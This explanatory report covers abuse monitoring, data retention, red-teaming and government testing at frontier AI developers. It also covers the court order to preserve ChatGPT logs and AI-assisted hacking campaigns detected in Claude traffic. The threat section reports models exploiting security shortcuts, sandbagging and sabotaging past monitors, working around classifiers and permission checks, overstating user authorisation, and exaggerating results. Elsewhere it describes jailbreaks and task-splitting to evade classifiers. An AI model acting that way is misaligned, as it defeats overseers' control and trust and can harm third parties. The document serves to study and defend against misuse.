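# Operational safeguards at frontier AI developers: abuse monitoring, data retention, bug bounties and government testing

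## The safeguards and what each is meant to stop

Operational safeguards are the measures a company takes to prevent and detect misuse of its AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train models at or near the highest level of capability. They usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, screen traffic with a second AI system, store records of use for a limited time, and employ people to investigate suspicious accounts. They also invite some outsiders to attack or examine the resulting system.

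The main worry is that models will help people develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and it has grown as models have become more capable. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some very complex biological tasks and could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A few weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

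### The path of a dangerous request

Suppose someone with a basic scientific education asks a model how to make a chemical weapon, intending to make one. Their message is the prompt, and the model's reply is the output. They may use a chat app such as ChatGPT or the API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model.

The first safeguard is the model's own training. Developers construct attacks on their models and train the models to refuse them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, developers need a specific example of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers keep finding new ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59%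 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one prompt in twelve, and an attacker can keep trying. The test prompts were attempts to defeat refusals, so the results don't show how Astra treats ordinary traffic.

The request also passes through a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI model that checks prompts and outputs during the conversation and blocks those that look dangerous. A classifier can miss a dangerous request (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive). Developers can reduce one kind of error at the expense of the other by changing how readily the classifier blocks. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, because this "safety margin" lets fewer dangerous ones through.

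Classifiers can block many legitimate questions along with dangerous ones. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its classifiers sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. In August, a retrained classifier cut these transfers by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, though questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Dangerous questions are hard to separate from legitimate ones because the same research can help someone treat people or poison them. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

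If the question gets past both the model and the classifier, the person has the answer, and the company has only its record of the exchange. OpenAI's API documentation describes an abuse-monitoring log that may hold prompts and outputs, along with data derived from them, such as classifier results. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default, a period called the retention window, and longer if the law requires it or if it needs the data to protect its services or other people. Some business customers get zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after processing a request. Even under ZDR, OpenAI keeps uploaded images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. It also reserves the right to exclude particular models from a customer's ZDR arrangement, with notice, when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

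Retaining conversations gives developers more time to check them for misuse. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that classifiers running on stored conversations can outperform those running live, because they do not have to keep pace with a waiting user. Some misuse is also visible only across many messages, and developers can look back for it only if they have stored the content. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a message that seems harmless alone but belongs to a worrying pattern across a long conversation or several conversations.

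People decide what happens after a flag. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They may dismiss the flag, pass the case to someone for closer investigation or find that the violation is serious enough for a ban. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most bans are known only to the company and the user, so the user can take the same question to a competitor.

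Refusals and classifiers can prevent harm, while logs and reviewers can only limit it afterwards. These later safeguards help more when a person needs the model for longer. Anthropic expects a novice building a chemical or biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a ban in the second week would still help a lot. It concedes that its protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance is enough.

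### Where outsiders come in

External red-teamers attack a system with its owner's permission, mostly looking for jailbreaks. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single task or a few, while a universal jailbreak works across many different forbidden requests. Developers fear universal jailbreaks most, because a novice would need answers to dozens of questions and a trick that worked only once would not provide them. There is no agreed cut-off between the two types. Anthropic uses "universal" to mean a technique that extracts detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a domain. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research group FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of danger.

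Government bodies test models mainly before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) both run pre-deployment tests, which can cover what a model is able to do and how well its safeguards hold. Anthropic promised in June 2026 to give US government testers early access for both kinds of test.

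Private specialists do similar work under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes teams that run their own evaluations, experts who try realistic tasks from their field, and reviewers who check OpenAI's methods without repeating its experiments. Some testers receive a version of the model with fewer safeguards, because a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks a dangerous skill or the safeguards are blocking it. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible. It asked outsiders to review this work because few organisations outside the large laboratories could have done it themselves. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to some of the reviewers' recommendations.

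Testers sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI offers to pay all of them, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the findings.

A bug bounty opens testing to a wider group by paying outsiders who report weaknesses, here mostly jailbreaks. This gives a person who finds one a reason to report it instead of posting or selling it. Bounty hunters can test a classifier before launch and keep attacking it afterwards, when government testers may have moved on to the next model. A few organisations review a company's whole argument that its model is safe enough. METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, is the main example.

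Outside researchers can run some tests without a developer's invitation. In July 2026 Timm and colleagues ran 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided combinations of known jailbreak techniques against four leading models. They found universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one by random search cost an estimated average of $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. This is a real difference between companies, but it doesn't show that the other two models are secure, because the study left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, which are among the most powerful. UK AISI's own experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the expert time needed to find one was rising for certain models.

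### Why developers stack imperfect layers

No single layer described so far is reliable on its own, and developers acknowledge this. They rely on defence in depth, which means using several layers so that each can catch what the others miss. Safety engineers often picture the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten weaker ones that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the chance that all fail together is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If they always fail in the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, and nine of the ten add nothing. The paper is about methods for training safe AI, but the same calculation applies to misuse safeguards.

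Real layers fall somewhere between, and Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured where for a set of checks on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of the actions they should have stopped would together miss about 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. One of those judges paired with a list of fixed text rules missed only 1.3%, close to what independence predicts, even though the rules alone performed worse than the judge. Adding a different kind of layer helped more than adding another of the same kind. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapted to the checks, and such an attacker would aim for the gaps that the layers share.

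At a frontier developer, the model that refuses requests and the classifier that monitors it are often both language models reading the same text, so a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. Layers can also fail together because one feeds the next. OpenAI says its experts review material for child sexual exploitation only when a classifier has flagged it, so they also miss whatever the classifier misses. A single decision about a customer can also remove several barriers at once. A customer with zero data retention leaves no content to search later, and Anthropic lets some vetted customers use models without the live classifiers.

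### Four threats

The lone misuser is the person in the example above, with one account and a clear aim. The live classifier is the safeguard most likely to detect them, because they eventually have to ask for something forbidden. The easiest way for them to get past it is to use a universal jailbreak that someone else has published. In 2025, Anthropic forecast that an effective one would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, assuming the company found and fixed each jailbreak quickly. Classifiers are less useful against someone who talks about planned violence without asking for technical help. Stored conversations and human review matter more in that case.

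An organised group can spread its work over many accounts and break a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists splitting tasks this way among the known ways around safeguards. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time has little evidence of the larger task. Developers have the best chance of detecting the group by analysing stored records to connect the accounts, but that chance shrinks as the retention period gets shorter.

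When someone steals a customer's credential, their traffic appears to come from a legitimate business. Thieves usually want an API key, the secret string that identifies a paying customer to the provider. A key from a customer exempt from live classifiers would let the thief use a model without them. Monitoring each account's behavior has the best chance of catching this, because the thief will probably use the model differently from the owner. Anthropic also pays threat-intelligence firms to watch for leaked keys and for markets that sell them, with particular attention to customers who have exemptions.

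The last threat is an AI agent that exceeds its instructions while doing an ordinary task, for example by breaking into a system that it was only supposed to work beside. Screening the user's prompt doesn't help, because the user has asked for nothing harmful. The safeguard to rely on is a monitor that follows the agent's written reasoning and actions and can halt it. OpenAI checked its models for this behavior by giving them the hardest tasks from a hacking test and leaving the surrounding security systems as a tempting shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried the shortcut in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

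OpenAI nevertheless put such monitoring on all of Astra's external work with tools. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. Anthropic's safety documentation for its model Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases, together with those in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, counting only what the monitor caught.

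The same limit applies to nearly every number a developer publishes about its safeguards. A company can count the requests it blocked and the accounts it banned, but not the misuse it never noticed. Outsiders have less information, since developers vary widely in how much they disclose. Assessing any safeguard therefore means asking what it catches, what it misses, and how anyone outside the company would know.

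## OpenAI's 30-day logs and the court order to keep deleted chats

A developer can check past conversations for misuse only while it still has them. OpenAI deletes most of its API logs within 30 days, and some business customers arrange for it to log none of their content. In 2025, in a copyright lawsuit unrelated to misuse, a US court ordered the company to keep conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

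### What OpenAI keeps from API customers

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use to enforce its usage rules, and it stores "application state" for features that need it, such as resuming a conversation. The 30-day default applies only to the logs, which OpenAI generates for nearly every API feature. OpenAI sets no maximum retention period for logs that it keeps longer for legal or protective reasons.

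Application state has different retention periods from the logs. The Responses API, one of the main ways to get text from a model, stores each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. Uploaded files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them, so a company that never deletes its chatbot's saved conversations leaves a record that remains even after the logs are deleted.

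Customers can ask OpenAI for one of two controls that keep their content out of the abuse-monitoring logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't change the storage features, so a company that wants resumable conversations might choose it. Zero Data Retention (ZDR) also turns off storage for the two main text services, even if the customer's software requests it. A company that wants as little as possible left on OpenAI's servers would choose ZDR.

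Customers need OpenAI's approval to use either control. They must apply through the sales team and accept additional requirements. They also become responsible for ensuring their users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law demands. This moves part of abuse monitoring to companies that may have much less experience of it. Customers who want their data stored outside the United States generally need one of these controls too, so a business may end up without content logs because it wanted its data in Japan or Canada.

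Zero data retention (ZDR) doesn't cover batch processing, file uploads, fine-tuning (further training of a model on the customer's own examples), saved conversations or hosted agents, which may store data even when the customer has ZDR switched on. If a law firm with ZDR uploads a contract through the files service, the contract stays on OpenAI's servers until someone deletes it or a preset expiry date passes. With some eligible services, OpenAI may also hold encrypted data computed from a prompt for up to 24 hours to speed up repeated requests. If the model calls an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep the data it receives.

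The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images applies under both controls, and OpenAI keeps each flagged image for a person to review. *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that the law requires OpenAI to report apparent material of this kind. The scanner will sometimes be wrong, so OpenAI will also keep some innocent images. The exception doesn't cover text, and OpenAI doesn't similarly retain a typed request for help with a weapon.

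For that, OpenAI relies on its right to exclude a model from a customer's arrangement. After written notice, it can keep content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. It can instead store the customer's content in encrypted logs for automated checks, which it calls Private Safety Processing. People review those logs only if the law requires it.

### Thirty days from when?

Unlike with the API, the 30-day period on ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans starts only when the user deletes a chat. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the chat then disappears from the user's account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. A ChatGPT conversation from 2023 that the user never deleted may therefore still be on OpenAI's servers, while an API log from January is normally gone by March.

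Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets out a 30-day rule for the company's strongest models. The rule also applies when Google and Microsoft sell access to those models through their cloud services. The Google and Microsoft rows below cover only this arrangement, not the terms for either company's own models or consumer apps. Anthropic stores conversations from its consumer apps under a separate policy.

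| Company | Use | Standard window | What can extend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Consumer: ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro (policy as stated in 2025) | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI | API, default abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | A legal requirement, or a need to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| OpenAI | API with ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring | No customer content in the logs | An image flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, or a model that OpenAI has excluded from the arrangement |
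| Anthropic | API, Mythos-class models (including Claude Fable 5.2) | 30 days, with ZDR for some eligible organisations | A flag from Anthropic's safety systems, or a legal requirement |
| Google | The same Anthropic models on Google Cloud | 30 days | The same exceptions |
| Microsoft | The same Anthropic models on Microsoft Foundry | 30 days | The same exceptions |

Every row that promises deletion has a legal exception. Most users had little reason to think about it before May 2025.

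### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that the companies had used millions of its articles without permission to build their AI systems. Other publishers later joined, including the Daily News and the Chicago Tribune. OpenAI's main defence is fair use, a doctrine of US copyright law that allows some copying without the owner's consent. The publishers also allege that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights, which made users' conversations potential evidence.

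The dispute over deleted chats reached Ona T. Wang, the magistrate judge handling the exchange of evidence, in January 2025. She at first refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, and asked instead whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI objected to a "carte blanche" order, pointing to users' wishes and to privacy laws around the world that provide for deletion. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told the court whether it would set the data aside voluntarily, and the publishers had returned with evidence that the volume of deleted chats was significant.

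On 13 May, Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied from that day until the court said otherwise. It covered chats that users chose to delete and data that privacy laws might require OpenAI to erase.

OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider two days later. It argued that it was already keeping tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing useful. It also argued that the burden was disproportionate and that the publishers were speculating about deleted chats before they had analysed the existing ones. Wang denied the request on 16 May in a second order in *In re OpenAI* (2025). She recalled a hypothetical she had put to OpenAI in January, in which a user finds a way to get Times articles out of ChatGPT without paying, hears about the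 lawsuit, and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence.

Wang was concerned that the surviving chats might be a biased sample. Suppose that 100 chats out of 10,000 reproduce newspaper text, and that users delete half of those but only a tenth of the rest. The surviving chats would then include 50 that reproduce newspaper text out of 8,960, or about 0.56%, when the true rate was 1%. Nobody had shown the court that users really delete such chats more often. If they don't, OpenAI was right that its existing records were enough. Wang encouraged both sides to suggest a way to test whether deleted and retained chats differed, but she kept the order in force in the meantime.

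Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reported that she tried to calm users' fears at a hearing on 27 May, repeating that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". OpenAI then took its objection to Sidney Stein, the district judge in charge of the case. In its filing in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (2025), the company called the order "sweeping" and "unprecedented", and argued that it threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people without any evidence to justify it. Stein rejected the objection on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he found it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Although this was an inference and not a measurement,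 it was enough to preserve possible evidence that would otherwise have been deleted within weeks.

### Who was covered, and when it ended

The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to API customers without a ZDR agreement. OpenAI listed ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (its version for universities) and API customers using ZDR as exempt. Wang had clarified at the May hearing that the order did not cover Enterprise, though another judge could have decided otherwise. ZDR customers were exempt because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and outputs and therefore had nothing to preserve. OpenAI did not list Modified Abuse Monitoring as an exemption, so by its wording, customers with only that control would have been covered for any conversations they still stored with OpenAI.

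OpenAI stored the preserved chats in a separate system under a legal hold. Only a small, audited team of legal and security staff could access them, and only to meet legal obligations. The extra months of storage therefore did not help abuse monitoring, because investigators could not search the held chats for patterns of misuse. The chats were still on OpenAI's servers and still exposed to theft or a further court order.

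OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months. The two sides negotiated the terms, which appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October. OpenAI resumed its normal deletion schedule for new data but had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

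OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving output from accounts linked to nearly 90 web domains that the publishers had named, wherever the users were. Many of the domains sound like news sites, such as newsfeedus.com and worldnewsera.com. This narrower duty was much closer to the publishers' complaint than the worldwide order had been.

The end of the order changed little for a ChatGPT user in the United States who had deleted a chat in June 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI said the data it still held dated from April to September of that year. The data probably starts in April because chats deleted then were still within their 30-day retention period when the order arrived. OpenAI said it would not give this data to the Times or anyone else "at this time".

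### The fight over 20 million chats

The publishers also wanted to read conversations and, by OpenAI's account, first demanded 1.4 billion of them. In July 2025 they asked the court for a sample of 120 million. OpenAI offered 20 million instead, with names and other identifying details removed by software it had built for the purpose. The publishers accepted the smaller number but reserved the right to ask for more.

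In October, OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the 20 million chats itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers' work. The publishers went back to court the next day to demand the full sample, and on 7 November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce it.

According to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), the company drew these chats at random from consumer conversations held between December 2022 and November 2024. Most were chats that users had left in their accounts, rather than deleted chats preserved in 2025. The sample excluded Business, Enterprise, Edu and API customers, so the people affected were individuals with no contract of their own to negotiate with OpenAI.

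OpenAI objected that almost all of these people had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In a memorandum to Stein on 24 November, OpenAI (2025) argued that the publishers had conceded that only 0.001% to 0.006% of the 20 million chats, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, might support their allegation of word-for-word copying. The company described the order as one of the largest transfers of personal information that a federal district court had ever required. It had offered the Times targeted searches and summary data about how people used ChatGPT, but the Times had refused both.

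The percentages make OpenAI's argument look stronger than it was. A few hundred examples would be enough to settle whether ChatGPT ever reproduces articles, but OpenAI was also relying on fair use, and how people normally use ChatGPT matters to that defense. A chat about a recipe could help OpenAI show that the product rarely substitutes for a newspaper. The publishers would want to check that claim against the whole sample, including the chats that didn't mention them.

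Stein accepted this reasoning when he upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), OpenAI had relied on an earlier wiretap case in which an appeals court gave heavy weight to privacy. Stein found that case different because the people on the wiretaps had been recorded secretly and perhaps illegally, whereas ChatGPT's users had given OpenAI their words voluntarily, and nobody disputed that the company could lawfully keep them. He also found no rule that required Wang to choose the least intrusive option.

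Both judges considered users' privacy. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* quotes Stein's finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" it against the relevance of the chats. The judges relied on three protections: the reduction from tens of billions of chats to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order restricting what the publishers could do with the material. Only the Times's outside lawyers and their technical consultants were to have access.

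It is hard to judge how much removing identifying details protects people. Software can delete a name, a phone number or a password, but it has more trouble when someone describes an unusual illness, a small town and a dispute with an employer in one conversation, and a colleague might recognise that person at once. The access limits therefore matter, and OpenAI says it set up controls to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

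### The dispute in 2026

OpenAI complied with the order, as it confirms in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered it to hand over another 88 million chats. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes these chats as anonymous and "recently discovered". They dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). That made them better evidence of what the model did without the filter. Together the two orders cover 108 million conversations, close to the 120 million that OpenAI had resisted handing over in 2025.

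In July the publishers asked the court to sanction OpenAI over its handling of evidence. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they accused OpenAI of deleting chat logs and of concealing, for two years, tools that could search its training data and ChatGPT's outputs for their work. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, Associated Press) reported the publishers' claim that an OpenAI employee's recent testimony contradicted the company's earlier statements. OpenAI rejected the accusations and cited the protection of its users, according to 24matins' *La guerre du copyright entre la presse américain et OpenAI* (2026).

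If the accusation about search tools is true, it weakens OpenAI's privacy argument in hindsight, because the company had asked the publishers to trust its search of the 20 million chats. The party that runs a search chooses the terms and decides what counts as a match, and the other side can't easily check what the search missed. Outsiders have a similar difficulty with abuse monitoring, where the developer searches its own records and reports what it found.

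The lawsuit's main question remains open. In August the court dismissed some of the claims, and in September the Trump administration sided with OpenAI on training on copyrighted work, as AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026) reported. On 2 November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on summary judgment, which can decide claims without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). A win for OpenAI on fair use would not undo the disclosure of the chats.

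### Legal demands as a cost of retention

OpenAI didn't break its written promise to users, because the promise had always made an exception for legal requirements. But few people who delete a chat expect it to be kept because of someone else's lawsuit. A company can promise to follow its own deletion schedule and to fight an order in court, but it can't promise to win, and OpenAI lost before both judges.

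The case is less direct evidence about records kept specifically for safety, because the 20 million chats were ordinary ChatGPT history and the sample excluded API customers. However, the preservation order also covered API content that OpenAI would normally have deleted within 30 days. The judges asked whether the data was relevant and the protections adequate, and their reasoning did not depend on why OpenAI had stored it. An abuse-monitoring log that met the same tests would get no special exemption, and a party in a divorce or trade-secrets case could also request one.

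Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argued that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect so much data in the first place. Privacy advocates also have reason to prefer short retention windows, which limit the damage because a court can't order a company to produce data it has already erased. But a court can order the company to stop erasing data, which immediately makes a 30-day window indefinite. Among API customers, only those with zero data retention (ZDR) were protected regardless of what a court ordered.

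The same customers are the hardest to monitor for misuse, because OpenAI normally has no more of their text to review than a court does. Keeping logs longer gives investigators more evidence but also increases what litigants can demand. A developer that keeps logs for safety can reduce this exposure by limiting what it stores and who can read it, but it can't guarantee that nobody else will ever see logs its own investigators can use.

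OpenAI responded in November 2025 by promising encryption on the user's own device, so that even OpenAI could not read private ChatGPT conversations. Automated systems would look for danger, and only serious cases, such as a threat to someone's life, might go to a small team of reviewers. If this works as described, a court order for millions of chats would yield mostly unreadable text. Reviewers would also lose access to that text, so they would depend much more on the automated systems to flag the conversations they needed to see.

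## How Anthropic found a state-linked hacking campaign in its own traffic

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computer systems and spy on them. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins and attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

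### What Anthropic noticed

Anthropic attributes the first alert to the sustained nature of the attack but hasn't explained exactly what triggered it. At the busiest point, the hackers' software sent thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for a person. Anthropic's web summary originally said thousands per second, and the company corrected it a day later. Claude was also taking in far more data than it was putting out as text, which Anthropic took as a sign that it was sorting through stolen files rather than explaining things to a person.

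The investigation took ten days, and Anthropic banned accounts as it found them. It told affected organisations "as appropriate", a phrase that doesn't make clear whether it told all 30 or so targets. It also worked with the authorities, which developers don't do for every account they ban.

### How much the AI did

The hackers chose each target and then started a program they had built around Claude. The program gave Claude separate tasks, such as mapping a network, looking for weaknesses or testing stolen passwords, and tracked the results. According to Anthropic, the hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take.

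Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this on the volume and pattern of requests but didn't publish the calculation, and the share depends on what one counts. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work. Measured by time, the human share of that job was about 3% or 4%. But these figures leave out building the program, which took skilled people and which Anthropic regards as the hardest part.

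### Why single requests looked harmless

Companies pay security testers to do many of the things the hackers did. A hospital might hire a firm to scan its network, check whether old passwords still work and see whether an intruder could reach patient records. The technical request looks much the same whether or not the hospital has agreed to it. The hackers also lied to Claude about the purpose of the work. Both Claude and a safety classifier have difficulty telling authorized testing from an attack, because they have no way to verify who owns the network.

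Several days of activity provide much more evidence. The same operators were probing many unrelated organisations at once, using passwords found inside one system to enter the next, and copying private data in bulk. A genuine tester has a client and agreed limits, and rarely needs to sort the client's secrets by intelligence value. Even this pattern isn't proof, since a security firm may automate tests for many clients, so someone still has to investigate.

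The campaign is good evidence for monitoring across requests, which found an operation that checks on individual requests had let through. It is weaker evidence for storing the full text of conversations, because Anthropic hasn't said how much its investigators relied on stored prompts rather than on the timing and number of requests, which a company can record without keeping what anyone wrote. Anthropic later used cases like this to justify a 30-day retention rule for its strongest models.

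### What detection came too late to stop

The hackers had already broken into several organisations when Anthropic detected them. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell whether it had been running for days or months. Anthropic also found signs that the hackers had passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying. Only a victim can close a back door in its own network, so Anthropic's warnings to victims may have mattered more than its bans on the hackers' Claude accounts.

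Anthropic's safeguards were not the only reason targets escaped. Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as discoveries. Murray (2025) suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that these errors might explain the low success rate. Some targets probably also had good defences.

### The missing technical evidence

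Security researchers quickly complained that they couldn't check Anthropic's account. Reports on hacking campaigns usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet addresses an attacker used or the fingerprints of malicious files, but Anthropic published none. Murray pointed out that other organisations therefore couldn't search their own systems for signs of the same hackers.

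Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, made the same complaint and added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" ones that defenders could already detect. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This probably helped the largest defenders, but a chemical manufacturer without such an agreement would have had to rely on Anthropic or one of its partners to get in touch.

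Other critics doubted the AI's independence. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that Daniel Card, another security researcher, called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for coming forward but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks the AI had really sped up, how often people had to intervene or how reliable the results were.

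Klein conceded part of this, telling CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic" and that a person had to review Claude's list of a target's systems before Claude began testing them. He saw the danger in one operator being able to do work that would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. That claim is more modest than Anthropic's headline claim of an attack carried out largely without human intervention, and the published evidence supports it better.

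Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were playing him, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. Regulatory capture means rules that end up protecting established companies from competitors. Anthropic does benefit from looking vigilant and from a belief that powerful AI needs careful handling, and Meta has its own interests as a competitor. We can't judge from either company's interests whether the break-ins happened as described.

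The attribution to China also relies largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited infrastructure and behaviour that overlapped with earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Office hours are weak evidence because so many people keep them, but Klein said he had more evidence that he couldn't reveal.

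Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely watched American model when they could use a private one. She suggested that they wanted to be seen. If she is right, the campaign was unusually easy to catch, and catching it is weak evidence that Anthropic could catch a group that tries to hide. But Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath in December 2025 that the group invested significant resources in getting around Anthropic's detection (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026).

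Graham's oath makes a deliberate falsehood less likely, but he represented the company that made the claim. The initial disclosure had none of the kinds of outside support that SC Media listed: indicators that researchers could analyse, statements from victims, confirmation by a government and review by an independent security firm.

### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers dozens of operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The one most like the 2025 campaign is GTG-10007, in which Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly 50 organisations. A lead AI agent split the work among many subagents. The operators kept target lists and stolen credentials from one session to the next, so Claude could resume an unfinished attack.

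| | GTG-1002, disclosed in November 2025 | GTG-10007, disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Roughly 30 organisations | Roughly 50 organisations |
| Successful intrusions | "A handful" | Three described, with no total |
| Who Anthropic blamed | A Chinese state-sponsored group | Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates, with no state sponsor named |
| Start of the campaign | Not given | Not given |
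| Date of detection | Mid-September 2025 | Not given |
| Indicators published with the case | None | None |

The most important change was that the later group used Claude to search for flaws that even the software's makers didn't know about. The 2025 hackers had relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available hacking tools. One of the later group's automated processes produced more than a dozen possible flaws of this kind in a month, and the group confirmed several in a major security product by testing them in its own laboratory. The rise from 30 targets to 50 is less important, and both groups used subagents and saved progress.

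The attackers had changed too. Two of the operators were computing students at a university in Hunan, and one was interviewing for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic's report also describes a lone French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic concluded that the methods it had seen in 2025 had spread to every kind of attacker it investigated.

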